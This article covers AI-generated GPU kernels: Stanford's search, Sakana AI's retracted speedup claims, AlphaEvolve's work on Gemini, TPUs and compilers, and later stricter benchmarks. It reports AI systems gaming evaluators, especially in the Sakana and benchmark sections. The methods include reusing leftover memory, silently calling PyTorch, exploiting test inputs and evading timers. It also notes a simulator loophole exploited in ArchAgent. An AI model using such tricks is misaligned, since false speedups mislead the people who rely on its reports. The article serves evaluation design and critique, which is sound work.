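The researchers thought that the usual feedback loop wasted effort because the model kept adjusting one kernel and seldom tried a different approach. In their version, the model first wrote optimization ideas in plain English, taking into account those it had already tried. It then turned each idea into several kernels, and the fastest ones became starting points for the next round. A weak implementation therefore did not rule out a good idea, and the search could follow several ideas at once. The researchers ran five rounds on ten Level 1 tasks, using OpenAI's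 o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the best kernels appeared in the fourth or fifth round. Both models were also much stronger than those in the first KernelBench tests, so the search method does not explain all of the improvement.

The published history of the convolution kernel shows which ideas made it faster. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds, and the first generated kernel took 7.02. A caching idea made it slightly slower. Rewriting the convolution as a matrix multiplication on tensor cores, with 16-bit numbers, cut the time to 3.46. The next big gains came from calculating certain memory positions once and reusing them, which cut the time to 1.91 and then to 1.37, just ahead of PyTorch. The final kernel ran at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed, which works out to about 0.78 milliseconds. Partway through, the researchers wrote one of the ideas themselves and supplied a matrix multiplication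 kernel from an earlier search.

### Why the 32-bit baseline was easier to beat

The inputs in these tests were 32-bit numbers (FP32). Most AI work now uses 16-bit formats, so engineers have concentrated on making those fast. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this focus may partly explain their results, in a passage quoted on frontpage, a site that reproduces discussions from the forum Hacker News.

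KernelBench's tolerance also let the generated kernels convert the inputs to 16-bit numbers, which take half as long to move and run faster on tensor cores. PyTorch's 32-bit operations cannot make that switch. One forum user tested the matrix multiplication kernel on random numbers between 0 and 1 and found a mean squared error of about 0.056, or a typical error of 0.24. The correct entries are around 1,000, so the typical error is about 0.02%, far inside the tolerance. But the user argued that the error was too large to describe the kernel as FP32. Another user found that the softmax kernel, by contrast, used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

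The random inputs also hid a problem with layer normalisation, which rescales a group of numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1. The test inputs already had that mean and variance, but a user who tried to reproduce the result found that the published kernel lost accuracy on data with a different mean. Such errors typically arise when a program computes the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For the numbers 9,999 and 10,001, the result should be 100,000,001 − 100,000,000 = 1, but 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven digits, so the program gets 0. The researchers later replaced the kernel with a stable one.

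Fixed sizes also helped. PyTorch has to handle inputs of any size, while a generated kernel can be written for the one size it will be tested on. Some of the test sizes were also unusual. The convolution has the shape of AlexNet's first layer, which few engineers still have reason to optimise. The layer normalisation task had 16 groups of about 4.2 million numbers each, whereas a language model normalises a few thousand numbers per token. With so few groups, a general kernel that assigns one processing unit to each would leave most of the GPU idle.

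Specialising a kernel for one size is reasonable if it will always run at that size, and many layers in a deployed model have fixed dimensions. The gains may not carry over to other hardware, though. On one forum user's laptop GPU, the matrix multiplication kernel ran at 72% of PyTorch's speed.

The same Stanford search did much worse with 16-bit inputs, the format that matters most for language models. CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B* reports that the search's kernels reached 52% of PyTorch's speed on matrix multiplication and 9% on attention.

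## February 2025: Sakana AI's claimed 100-fold speedups

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels and then improve them. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch did, and up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). METR's best kernels, published six days earlier, had averaged a 2.01x speedup. Within a day, users of X found that one of Sakana's most impressive kernels was slower than PyTorch, and the company apologised.

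### How the system worked

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages, which they applied to all 250 KernelBench tasks:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function that takes every parameter as an input. This makes the next stage easier.
2. A model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel does not compile or gives a wrong answer, another model call summarises the error and the model tries again, up to ten times.
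3. An evolutionary search looks for faster versions. In each of ten rounds, a group of models writes four new kernels and the evaluator tests them on an H100. The prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, arranged from slowest to fastest.
4. An archive stores the finished kernels. For a new task, the system looks up the most similar tasks in the archive and adds their kernels to the prompt.

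The search used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o without further training. It also combined kernels: the system sorted earlier ones into three groups by code similarity, took the fastest from each group, and asked a model to merge their best features. Optimizing one kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

Error messages helped a great deal with translation. OpenAI's o1-preview translated 63 of the 100 Level 1 tasks in ten independent attempts, and 89 when it was given the error messages. The archive helped less, leading to working kernels for 6 of 15 tasks that the system had previously failed. Three of those six ran between 30 and 100 times slower than PyTorch.

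Most of the speedups were modest, with a median of 1.34x over direct PyTorch across all 250 tasks. On ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the best kernel reached 1.44x, mostly by fusing an addition with the step after it. The claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times came from a few tasks. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues listed 381x for instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of an image separately, and 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

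The system optimized only the forward pass, the part of the computation that inference uses, although some press coverage described it as a way to speed up training.

### Outsiders time the kernels

Sakana had released about 30,000 kernels, some 17,000 of which had passed its correctness check, so anyone with a suitable GPU could time them. One X user tried a kernel, probably the one for lower triangular matrices, that Sakana had listed with a speedup of about 150x, and found that it ran about three times slower than the baseline.

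A short calculation would have cast doubt on that result. In the product of two lower triangular matrices, the entry in row i and column j needs only i − j + 1 multiplications, because the other terms are zero. For large matrices, this adds up to about a sixth of the multiplications in an ordinary product. A kernel that skipped every zero would therefore be about six times as fast. To reach 147x, it would also have to use the chip about 25 times as efficiently as NVIDIA's cuBLAS library does.

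Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's code contained a subtle error. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, he added that the company had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results" and should have stopped to ask why. The same kernel on the same chip should take roughly the same time in every run, so a large difference usually means the measurement or the code is wrong.

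### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

The main exploit depended on leftover data in the GPU's memory. Suppose the task is to double the numbers 3 and 5.

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch program, which writes the answer, 6 and 10, into two slots of memory.
2. The evaluator copies the answer elsewhere for later comparison and releases the two slots. This makes them available again but does not erase them.
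3. The new program asks for two slots to hold its output. PyTorch hands back the two it has just released, because they are the right size.
4. The new kernel does nothing.
5. The evaluator looks in the output slots, finds 6 and 10, and marks the kernel as correct.

The kernel does nothing, so it finishes almost instantly and its measured speedup is huge. METR believed the same flaw caused its own implausibly fast result. Evaluators can prevent this by running the new kernel first, as Kevin's developers later did, or by filling the released memory with wrong numbers.

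A kernel like this may start as an ordinary bug, such as a wrong index that makes every thread stop before it has written anything. A sound evaluator would reject the kernel for its wrong output, but Sakana's could pass it as correct and extremely fast. The subtle error Beyer described and the memory exploit Sakana described may therefore be the same failure.

The constant-answer tasks that METR had removed from KernelBench are a separate problem. One task performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result down to a single number at each position, and applies softmax to that number. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a single weight is always 1. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), Sakana's revised paper from September 2025, shows a kernel that uses this fact to write the same constant everywhere, which makes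 it 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. The generated code includes a comment with the same explanation.

This kernel's speedup is worthless because nobody needs a network that performs a long calculation and then discards the result. The kernel gives the right answer for every input, so a better correctness check would not catch it, and removing such speedups requires better tasks.

### The apology and the amended paper

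In a statement on 21 February, Sakana said that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company had strengthened its evaluator, and it promised to revise the paper and apologized to readers for its "oversight". Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

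Sakana then amended the original paper. In the new text, it thanks the X user main_horse for identifying the problem and says the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", without giving a number. A chart in the amended version shows a speedup of about 4.1x for instance normalisation, compared with 381x on the project page. For lower triangular matrices, the highest figure in the paper's charts is 4.4x instead of 147x. The 4.4x figure is within the sixfold limit on savings from skipping zeros. The project page still listed the old figures in November 2025.

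The amended paper still advertised speedups of 50x or more, which came from flawed tasks. One was multiplication by a diagonal matrix (57x), where the PyTorch program does much unnecessary work. Another was the softmax task with the constant answer (84x). All four Level 2 kernels that Lange and colleagues highlighted in a table came from tasks that Sakana's September paper excluded.

### From 3.13x to 1.49x

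For the September paper, the team ran an updated version of the system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x after the team removed tasks they considered contaminated.

Most of Sakana's filters closely followed METR's, but Sakana also excluded a task if Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that its PyTorch program was inefficient or did redundant work. The filters removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, a much larger share than METR had removed. Most of the tasks Sakana removed failed only on Claude's judgement.

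Some of those exclusions look too strict. One excluded task is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). This sequence is common in real networks, so a kernel that fuses the steps is useful. A different reasonable filter would therefore give an average other than 1.49x. Still, the drop shows that flawed tasks produced much of the apparent gain, even after Sakana had repaired its evaluator.

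### A stricter benchmark

The same paper introduced a benchmark called robust-kbench. It has far fewer tasks than KernelBench, taken from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, ResNet-18, and transformers such as Meta's Llama language model. Its checks are stricter in several ways:

- A kernel has to give correct answers for several input sizes, several ways of setting the network's parameters, and several sets of random numbers. KernelBench used one size per task.
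- The permitted error is 0.00001, a thousandth of KernelBench's tolerance.
- The evaluator can measure time by more than one method. For the main results, it averaged 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs.
- Some tasks cover the backward pass, which only training needs.

Lange and colleagues report a maximum speedup of 2.5x on forward passes and smaller gains on backward passes. Their detailed results, some of which appear below, include some larger figures and show how much the speedup depends on the baseline. All are for an H100.

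| Operation | Against direct PyTorch | Against compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, forward | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama's normalisation step, forward | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| ResNet block, forward | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| Llama feedforward block, forward | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| Digit network, error measure, forward | 0.91x | 24.87x |
| Digit network, linear layer, forward | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| Digit network, linear layer, backward | 1.19x | 1.84x |
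| Digit network, error measure, backward | 0.97x | 1.98x |

The layer normalisation kernel was more than 12 times as fast as direct PyTorch but less than a fifth as fast as compiled PyTorch, so a user would do better to turn on the compiler. The error measure's kernel was slower than direct PyTorch but looked almost 25 times faster than compiled PyTorch. The digit network is tiny, so the compiler's fixed overhead probably accounts for much of that figure.

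For the cost of language models, the most important row is the Llama feedforward block, which consists mainly of large matrix multiplications. The system did not speed this block up, and the original paper had also found matrix multiplication hard to improve. Llama's normalisation step became almost four times as fast, but by Amdahl's law this saves little if the step takes only a small part of the total time.

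No backward-pass kernel in the full results was more than 1.20 times as fast as direct PyTorch on an H100. Lange and colleagues suggest that language models have seen few such kernels, and that fusing operations while also recalculating intermediate results is difficult. The backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in training, so these small speedups limit how much time the system could save in training.

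The gains also depended on input size and hardware. The kernels for layer normalisation and for one layer of the digit network became relatively slower on input sizes not used in the search, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, the ResNet speedup fell from 2.49x to 1.34x.

In the researchers' tests, the evolutionary search did better on some tasks than asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 40 kernels and keeping the best. Claude produced no working ResNet kernel, and its best version of one combined layer ran at 0.39x, compared with 2.65x for Sakana's system. But Claude alone did better on the digit network's error measure, at 1.83x.

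### Language models as verifiers

Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, and testing it occupies a GPU. The September system therefore used language models to screen kernels before testing. Each round produced eight candidates. Three verifiers checked each candidate's code, one for compilation errors, one for faulty memory access and one for numerical errors. The four candidates with the most votes were then tested on the GPU.

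The researchers had a language model write the verifiers' instructions and revise them repeatedly after seeing which kernels the verifiers had misjudged. The final accuracies were 82% for compilation, 80% for memory access and 73% for numerical errors. Half the kernels in each test set were faulty, so guessing would score 50%. Each set contained only 30 kernels, so these percentages could easily be off by several points.

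During the search, the verifiers raised the share of working kernels on forward passes from 55–70% to 80–85%. This made the search cheaper, and model fees fell to about $5 per kernel, a third of the cost in February. But the verifiers are too unreliable to replace tests on a GPU, and none of their three assignments is to look for reward hacking. Protection against false speedups still has to come mainly from the evaluator and the choice of tasks.

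### Did the system cheat?

Sakana in its statement and Ha in the interview both attributed the failure to cheating by the system. The newsletter Import AI (2025) similarly compared the system to a student who marks their own homework. The word "cheating" suggests that a model worked out how to fool the evaluator and then wrote a kernel to do it. That may have happened, but selection alone is enough to explain the result.

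Sakana's archive contains 30,615 kernels. If bugs caused one in a thousand to do nothing and still pass the check, there would be about 30 such kernels. Each would probably be the fastest for its task, and the search always keeps the fastest. The search would also put that kernel last in the next prompt, as the best example so far, and the models might copy its bug. None of this requires a model to detect the evaluator's flaw or learn from its reward, and the models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

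Later cases provide stronger evidence of intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes many examples from that year that look deliberate. In some, the models write in their reasoning about how they are being graded. The softmax comment in Sakana's code is weaker evidence, because the model had noticed a true fact about the task, not a weakness in the evaluator.

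Critics put more of the blame on the researchers. In a post that appears in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a Japanese page of notes on the case, AI researcher Shane Gu complained that the researchers had skipped even intuitive tests. Halfacree wrote in his original article, before the apology, that Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. So the company knew about this type of exploit before the announcement, but its first fix had not been enough.

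A comparison with the limits of the hardware could have caught the worst results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence later explained how to do this, using the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

- The arithmetic takes about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations a second, this needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The chip has to move about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

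The larger number is the minimum runtime, so any kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, for example, the highest possible speedup would be 1.45x.

The critics' view explains more of what went wrong. A search that tests thousands of programs is likely to find any flaw in its evaluator, whether or not there is any intent to cheat. Researchers can expect this and check the fastest results by hand before announcing them. Sakana deserves credit for releasing its kernels, since outsiders could not have found the error within a day from the speedups alone.

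Knowing about the problem does not always prevent it. In January 2026, the AI company Wafer reported in its *Case Study* that its agent had written a kernel with an apparent 104x speedup. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, but it passed Wafer's checks until the team added a test that the output was the same on every run.

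## May 2025: AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Three months after Sakana's apology, Google DeepMind reported a far smaller speedup that Google was already using. AlphaEvolve, which had also produced the Borg scheduling rule, had written a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Versions of Gemini had proposed the code changes, so Google presented the result as Gemini improving its own training.

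### What the rule chooses

The kernel needs three tile sizes to multiply a matrix A by a matrix B. M is the number of rows of A it handles at once, P is the number of columns of B, and N is how far it advances at each step along the dimension the two matrices share.

Suppose A is 8,192 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × 8,192, and the kernel uses M = 512, N = 1,024 and P = 512. The result divides into 16 × 16 = 256 tiles, and each tile takes four steps. At two bytes per number, the blocks of A and B used in each step take about 1 megabyte of fast memory each. The running totals take another megabyte if the kernel stores them at four bytes each. Doubling M and P would halve the number of times the kernel fetches each number from slow memory but raise the fast memory needed from 3 megabytes to 8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the chip, the matrix shapes and what else needs the space.

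A tiling heuristic is a function that takes the shapes of A and B and returns M, N and P. According to Novikov and colleagues, an engineer who writes one must know which block shapes suit the chip's multiplication unit, how much memory neighbouring operations need, which extra operations the compiler has fused into the kernel, and various details of the compiler.

The alternative is an autotuner, which times many tile sizes on the chip and keeps the fastest. It requires less expertise, but whenever researchers change the shape of a matrix, they have to wait for it to run again. A good heuristic picks tile sizes immediately for any shape. AlphaEvolve searched for such a heuristic, whereas Google's earlier TPU tuners had searched for the tile sizes themselves.

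### How AlphaEvolve found it

The researchers automatically collected real input shapes from the kernel's users and split them in half. AlphaEvolve used one half for its search. It rewrote the heuristic repeatedly, timed the kernel on real TPUs with the tile sizes each version selected, and built on the versions that made the kernel run fastest. The researchers kept the other half to test whether the final heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

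Without this test, AlphaEvolve could have done well by listing the best tile sizes for known shapes, which would be useless for a new shape. But both halves came from the same users, so a rule that passes the test might still do badly on a future model with very different dimensions.

The search was much safer than Sakana's because AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided its work. A bad rule could make the kernel slow or require more fast memory than the chip has, but it could not make the kernel skip the multiplication. The evaluator therefore mainly had to measure how long the kernel took to run.

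This guarantee covers the mathematics but not the rounding. Cano and colleagues found that changing the tile size can affect rounding enough to lower a model's accuracy. Novikov and colleagues do not discuss rounding in the Gemini kernel.

### From 23% to 1%

The 23% is an average gain over a heuristic that Google's experts had designed. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether they averaged over only the held-out shapes or all of them. They also report a "corresponding" 1% cut in Gemini's overall training time.

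Amdahl's law links the two figures. The time saved is f(1 − 1/s), where f is the kernel's share of the running time and s is its speedup. Here the saving is known and f is not, so the formula has to be turned round:

f = time saved / (1 − 1/s)

The answer depends on what Google meant by 23%:

| Meaning of "23%" | s | Kernel's share of training time before | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its speed rose by 23% | 1.23 | 5.3% | 4.4% |
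| Its running time fell by 23% | 1.30 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 4 to 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve achieved roughly a fifth of that saving, and further work on the same kernel could save at most another 3 to 4%.

These estimates are rough. Google rounded the saving to a whole number, so if the true figure was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's original share was between about 2% and 8%. The average may also give a rare shape as much weight as one used constantly in training. If Google calculated the 1% from the kernel's known share instead of timing whole training runs, the formula just recovers the share Google started with.

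Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a kernel that takes 5% of the training time presumably handles only some of the multiplications. This kernel is one of the custom kernels that Google's engineers write in a language called Pallas. The XLA compiler can generate other kernels automatically.

### Attention on GPUs

In a second project, AlphaEvolve worked on the attention computation in a heavily used transformer that Google runs on GPUs. This work applied to inference, so it did not contribute to the 1% saving in training.

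Google's engineers had written a FlashAttention kernel in Pallas, with ordinary code around it to prepare the inputs and process the outputs. The XLA compiler translates such a program in stages, each adding detail about how the chip will run it. AlphaEvolve edited the program's intermediate representations, the code that XLA produced at these stages. Engineers rarely edit this code by hand, because the compiler writes it for debugging and has already optimized it heavily.

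AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The effect on the total time needed to generate a token depends on how much of that time attention takes, which Google did not publish. If, for example, the kernel takes 20% of the time and the surrounding code takes 5%, the model would generate a token in 5.5% less time, assuming both published percentages are increases in speed rather than reductions in running time.

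Here AlphaEvolve could have broken the calculation, so the evaluator compared every version's output with that of the original code on random inputs. Such tests had missed several faulty kernels in other projects, and Google did not rely on them alone. Human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This check takes skilled labour, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new kernel.

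The attention result is narrower than the tiling rule because it applies to one configuration of one model. Novikov and colleagues also do not report that Google deployed the new code. They suggest that engineers could build the improvements into the compiler, which would benefit other models.

### A change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve also worked on an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, and the aim was to reduce its area and power use without changing what it computes. Engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a programming language for hardware.

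AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the circuit that removed unnecessary bits. Google has not published the circuit, but an adder shows how bits can be unnecessary. The sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits in 10 bits. If the adder has 12 bits for the sum, two of them are always zero, and the wires and logic that carry them waste space and power.

TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues add that synthesis tools had independently found the same improvement. These tools later turn the Verilog into a network of logic gates, and they routinely remove logic that cannot affect the output. The finished chip might therefore have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. The benefit was that AlphaEvolve put the simplification in the source code, where engineers could see it early and build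 on it.

### Two accounts of the same results

Google DeepMind published a blog post on 14 May 2025 and a white paper dated two days later. They differ on several points:

| | Blog post | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Expert work that the kernel search replaced | Weeks | Several months |
| Time the search took | Days | Days |
| Speedup of the attention kernel | Up to 32.5% | 32% |
| Speedup of the code around it | Not given | 15% |
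| Other tools also caught the TPU change | Not mentioned | Yes |

The first difference matters most because the saving in engineers' time may be worth more to Google than the faster kernel. Cutting the work to three days is a sevenfold gain if it previously took three weeks, and a sixtyfold gain if it took six months. Neither account gives the number of engineers or explains how Google made its estimate.

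Later publicity made the circuit result sound larger. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria wrote in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of Google's next TPUs by discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits. The white paper had described one circuit and said only that the approach could shorten the time needed to bring a chip to market.

### Chips and caches in 2026

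By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, according to Novikov and colleagues. They quote Jeff Dean as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. This circuit is probably different from the 2025 one, since standard tools had also found that earlier change. Google has given no figures for the area or power the new circuit saves.

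More is known about the cache rules that Google mentioned in the same report, which are for the caches inside ordinary processors. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule for discarding cached data in ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. In two days it found a rule that let the simulated processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule, in tests on recordings of Google's workloads. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs that researchers had studied for years, it gained 0.9% after 18 days of search. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people took three to five times as long to develop the earlier rules.

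Simulating a single SPEC program could take more than 12 hours, so the search used short runs of 100 million instructions, and the researchers checked the results on runs of a billion. Some gains disappeared in the longer runs. The search also exploited a loophole in the simulator, whose developers had assumed that users would act in good faith. At other times the language models ignored the limits in their prompts and produced designs that nobody could build in hardware. The researchers therefore penalised long programs and checked the final designs by hand.

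### Magellan and compiler rules

Compilers contain many hand-written rules, some of which resemble the tiling heuristic. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite rules in LLVM, an open-source compiler that Google uses for products such as Chrome on Android. Their main test was inlining, in which the compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the overhead of the call and often allows further simplification, but too many copies make the program larger.

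Magellan divides the work between a language model and a conventional tuner:

1. The language model writes a rule in C++ and leaves its numerical thresholds as adjustable settings.
2. The system rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a real program and measures the result.
3. The tuner tries different values for the settings while the rule's logic stays the same.
4. AlphaEvolve receives the best score and writes the next version of the rule.

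When the language model had to choose the numbers as well, over 65% of its attempts were invalid. With the tuner, 13% were invalid, and Magellan took about five hours to reduce the size of a search application by 5%. The compiler separately checks that each inlining decision is allowed, so a bad rule cannot make the compiled program incorrect.

Without the tuner, a search lasting a day and a half produced a rule that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. Magellan's rule had 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's, although LLVM's rule also has to serve other goals. On more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%.

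But Google had already replaced LLVM's rule with a neural network for this task, and the network achieved 8.52% on the same programs. In a May 2026 report, Google credits AlphaEvolve with insights that cut the storage needed for software by nearly 9%, probably referring to this result. If so, almost all of that saving was available before Magellan. The new rule's main advantage is that engineers can read and maintain it like the rest of the compiler, without installing or retraining a neural network.

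Making programs faster was harder. Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stopped improving while the test program was still 2.4% slower than with LLVM's rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started from the same rule and had also failed to beat LLVM's after about a week. When it started instead from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, it produced one that was 0.61% better than LLVM's.

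Two early experiments involved XLA, the compiler behind Gemini. In one, Magellan's rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a program lowered the estimated cost of the chosen version by 7% compared with hand-written rules. In the other, Magellan had to divide a model's operations among several chips, and after a week its results were comparable to the best entries in a public contest. These tasks are closer to AI training than inlining is, but both results are scores on a cost formula, not measured running times.

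### Customers' results

AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, and customers can run the evaluator on their own machines. Two customers have reported much larger gains than Google's 1% on Gemini.

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improve the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote Klarna's engineers as saying that it explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". The doubling applies to the whole training pipeline, so Amdahl's law does not reduce it.

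Comparing the Klarna and Gemini results is unfair to Google's engineers, because AlphaEvolve could redesign Klarna's model but could change only tile sizes in the Gemini project. Klarna's original pipeline may also have had more room for improvement than the Gemini kernel, which a large team had tuned for years. Google's account does not describe the pipeline or explain how Klarna measured quality.

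Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, used AlphaEvolve on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. The slowest step was the Ewald summation, which calculates long-range effects between atoms. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve replaced the simple loops in Schrödinger's PyTorch code for this step with batches of matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU much better. The speed score rose about 3.8x, from 7.9 to nearly 30. At first, only 40 of 5,000 programs were both correct and faster than the original, but the success rate eventually passed 60%.

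Sanu and Nawalgaria say that training and inference both became four times as fast. A 3.8x speedup of one step, the summation, cannot do this alone. Even if the summation took 90% of the time, the whole job would run only about three times as fast. The fourfold figure may include gains from a second slow step, listing each atom's neighbours, or it may be the summation's own speedup, rounded up. Either way, the baseline was weak, because loops of this kind leave most of a GPU idle.

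Other customers' projects concern AI infrastructure more directly. Pebble, a company that works on serving AI models, used AlphaEvolve to improve an NVIDIA tool that predicts how fast a model will run on a given set of GPUs. The tool had applied the same correction factor, 0.8, to every workload. AlphaEvolve found a formula that cut the tool's errors by 56%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to write kernels for AMD GPUs, but Google's account doesn't include speedup figures.

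### Self-improvement or autotuning?

Google's descriptions emphasise self-improvement. Novikov and colleagues call the tiling rule a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training process, and Dean described the TPU work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist at Google Cloud, has written about bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more problems.

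Gemini 2.0 models wrote code that made training Gemini models faster, and a better model might write better code. Each cycle of this feedback loop has a very small effect, however. A developer who uses the 1% saving for more training gets about 1% more computation, which would hardly change the model's ability to write heuristics. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by 9.6%, but most of them would have to come from other parts of the system, because further improvements to this kernel could save at most 3 to 4%. People also chose the kernel, built the evaluator and decided to use the result.

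The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) was more sceptical in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. He found the efficiency gains impressive but said Google had not published enough to evaluate them in depth. He objected to calling AlphaEvolve an agent, comparing it to a desk calculator or a compiler. He also doubted that it had been shown to write anything except Python, which was too harsh, since the TPU circuit was in Verilog. Magellan and ArchAgent have since produced C++.

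AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel is more accurately described as good autotuning. Like the tuners Google had used for years, it searched for settings that made existing code run faster, but it produced a rule for choosing settings instead of a list of them. Writing that rule as a program was a real advance, and the same system could also work on circuits and compilers. But the saving was typical of tuning. Google's daily tile-size tuner had already saved about 2% of all Google's TPU time.

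It is harder to know what engineers would have achieved without AlphaEvolve. A useful comparison would be an autotuner that tried every reasonable tile size for each shape, because no heuristic can beat the best size for every shape. Google has not reported how close the new rule comes to that limit. The old rule was evidently much further from it than XLA's hand-written formula was in tests by Kaufman and colleagues, since the Gemini kernel had room for a 23% gain. Experts might have found much of the same improvement in several months, in which case AlphaEvolve delivered it sooner and freed them for other work.

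Google has published comparisons of AlphaEvolve with another automated method for two of the related cases, the 2025 TPU circuit and the inlining rule for smaller programs. In both, the other method had found nearly everything that AlphaEvolve did. Two cases are too few to show whether the same is true of the tiling rule, but they are a reason not to credit AlphaEvolve with the whole 1%.

Davis also asked how much human time and computing power the results had required, and how many attempts had failed. Google has not published these figures for the Gemini kernel, but a rough calculation gives a range for the computing cost. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates. If it tested 5,000, and each took ten minutes on one chip, the tests would use about 830 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, they would cost about $1,700. If each candidate took 100 hours,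 which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve in general, the tests would cost $1 million.

The lower figure is much more plausible for a kernel that runs in a fraction of a second. At the same price, a training run using 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million, and saving 1% of that would be worth about $430,000. The search would then pay for itself many times over in a single run, even counting the language model's fees and the salaries of the engineers who set it up.

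## 2025 to 2026: stricter tests of AI-written kernels

A language model that writes a whole kernel can leave out some of the work, whereas AlphaEvolve could change only how the Gemini kernel divided its work. After Sakana's apology, researchers at Stanford, NVIDIA and Meta built tests that were harder to cheat and used them to measure how much of the reported speedup remained. Under the strictest of these tests, published in July 2026, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x.

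### How a kernel can look fast without being fast

In *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 update of its benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence listed the exploits it had seen most often, and later studies added more. One is the leftover answer in memory that misled Sakana. These are the other main kinds:

- The program calls the library it was supposed to replace. It hands the work to PyTorch or cuBLAS and gets the right answer, but the model has not written a kernel.
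- The program contains a new kernel but does not use it. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe programs that ran a kernel and ignored its result, and others with a condition that always sent the work to PyTorch. Some kernels only added zero to an answer that PyTorch had already computed.
- The kernel exploits the test inputs. It leaves out work that makes no difference to the numbers in the test, such as handling negative values when every input is positive.
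- The kernel uses less precise numbers than the baseline, as some of Stanford's did. Many users can accept the extra rounding, but part of the speedup then comes from the number format, which the user could also have changed in PyTorch.
- The timer misses some of the work. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, and a timer that watches one stream will not notice a kernel running in another. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, also guards against programs that tamper with the timer or return a placeholder and postpone the calculation until the evaluator checks the answer.

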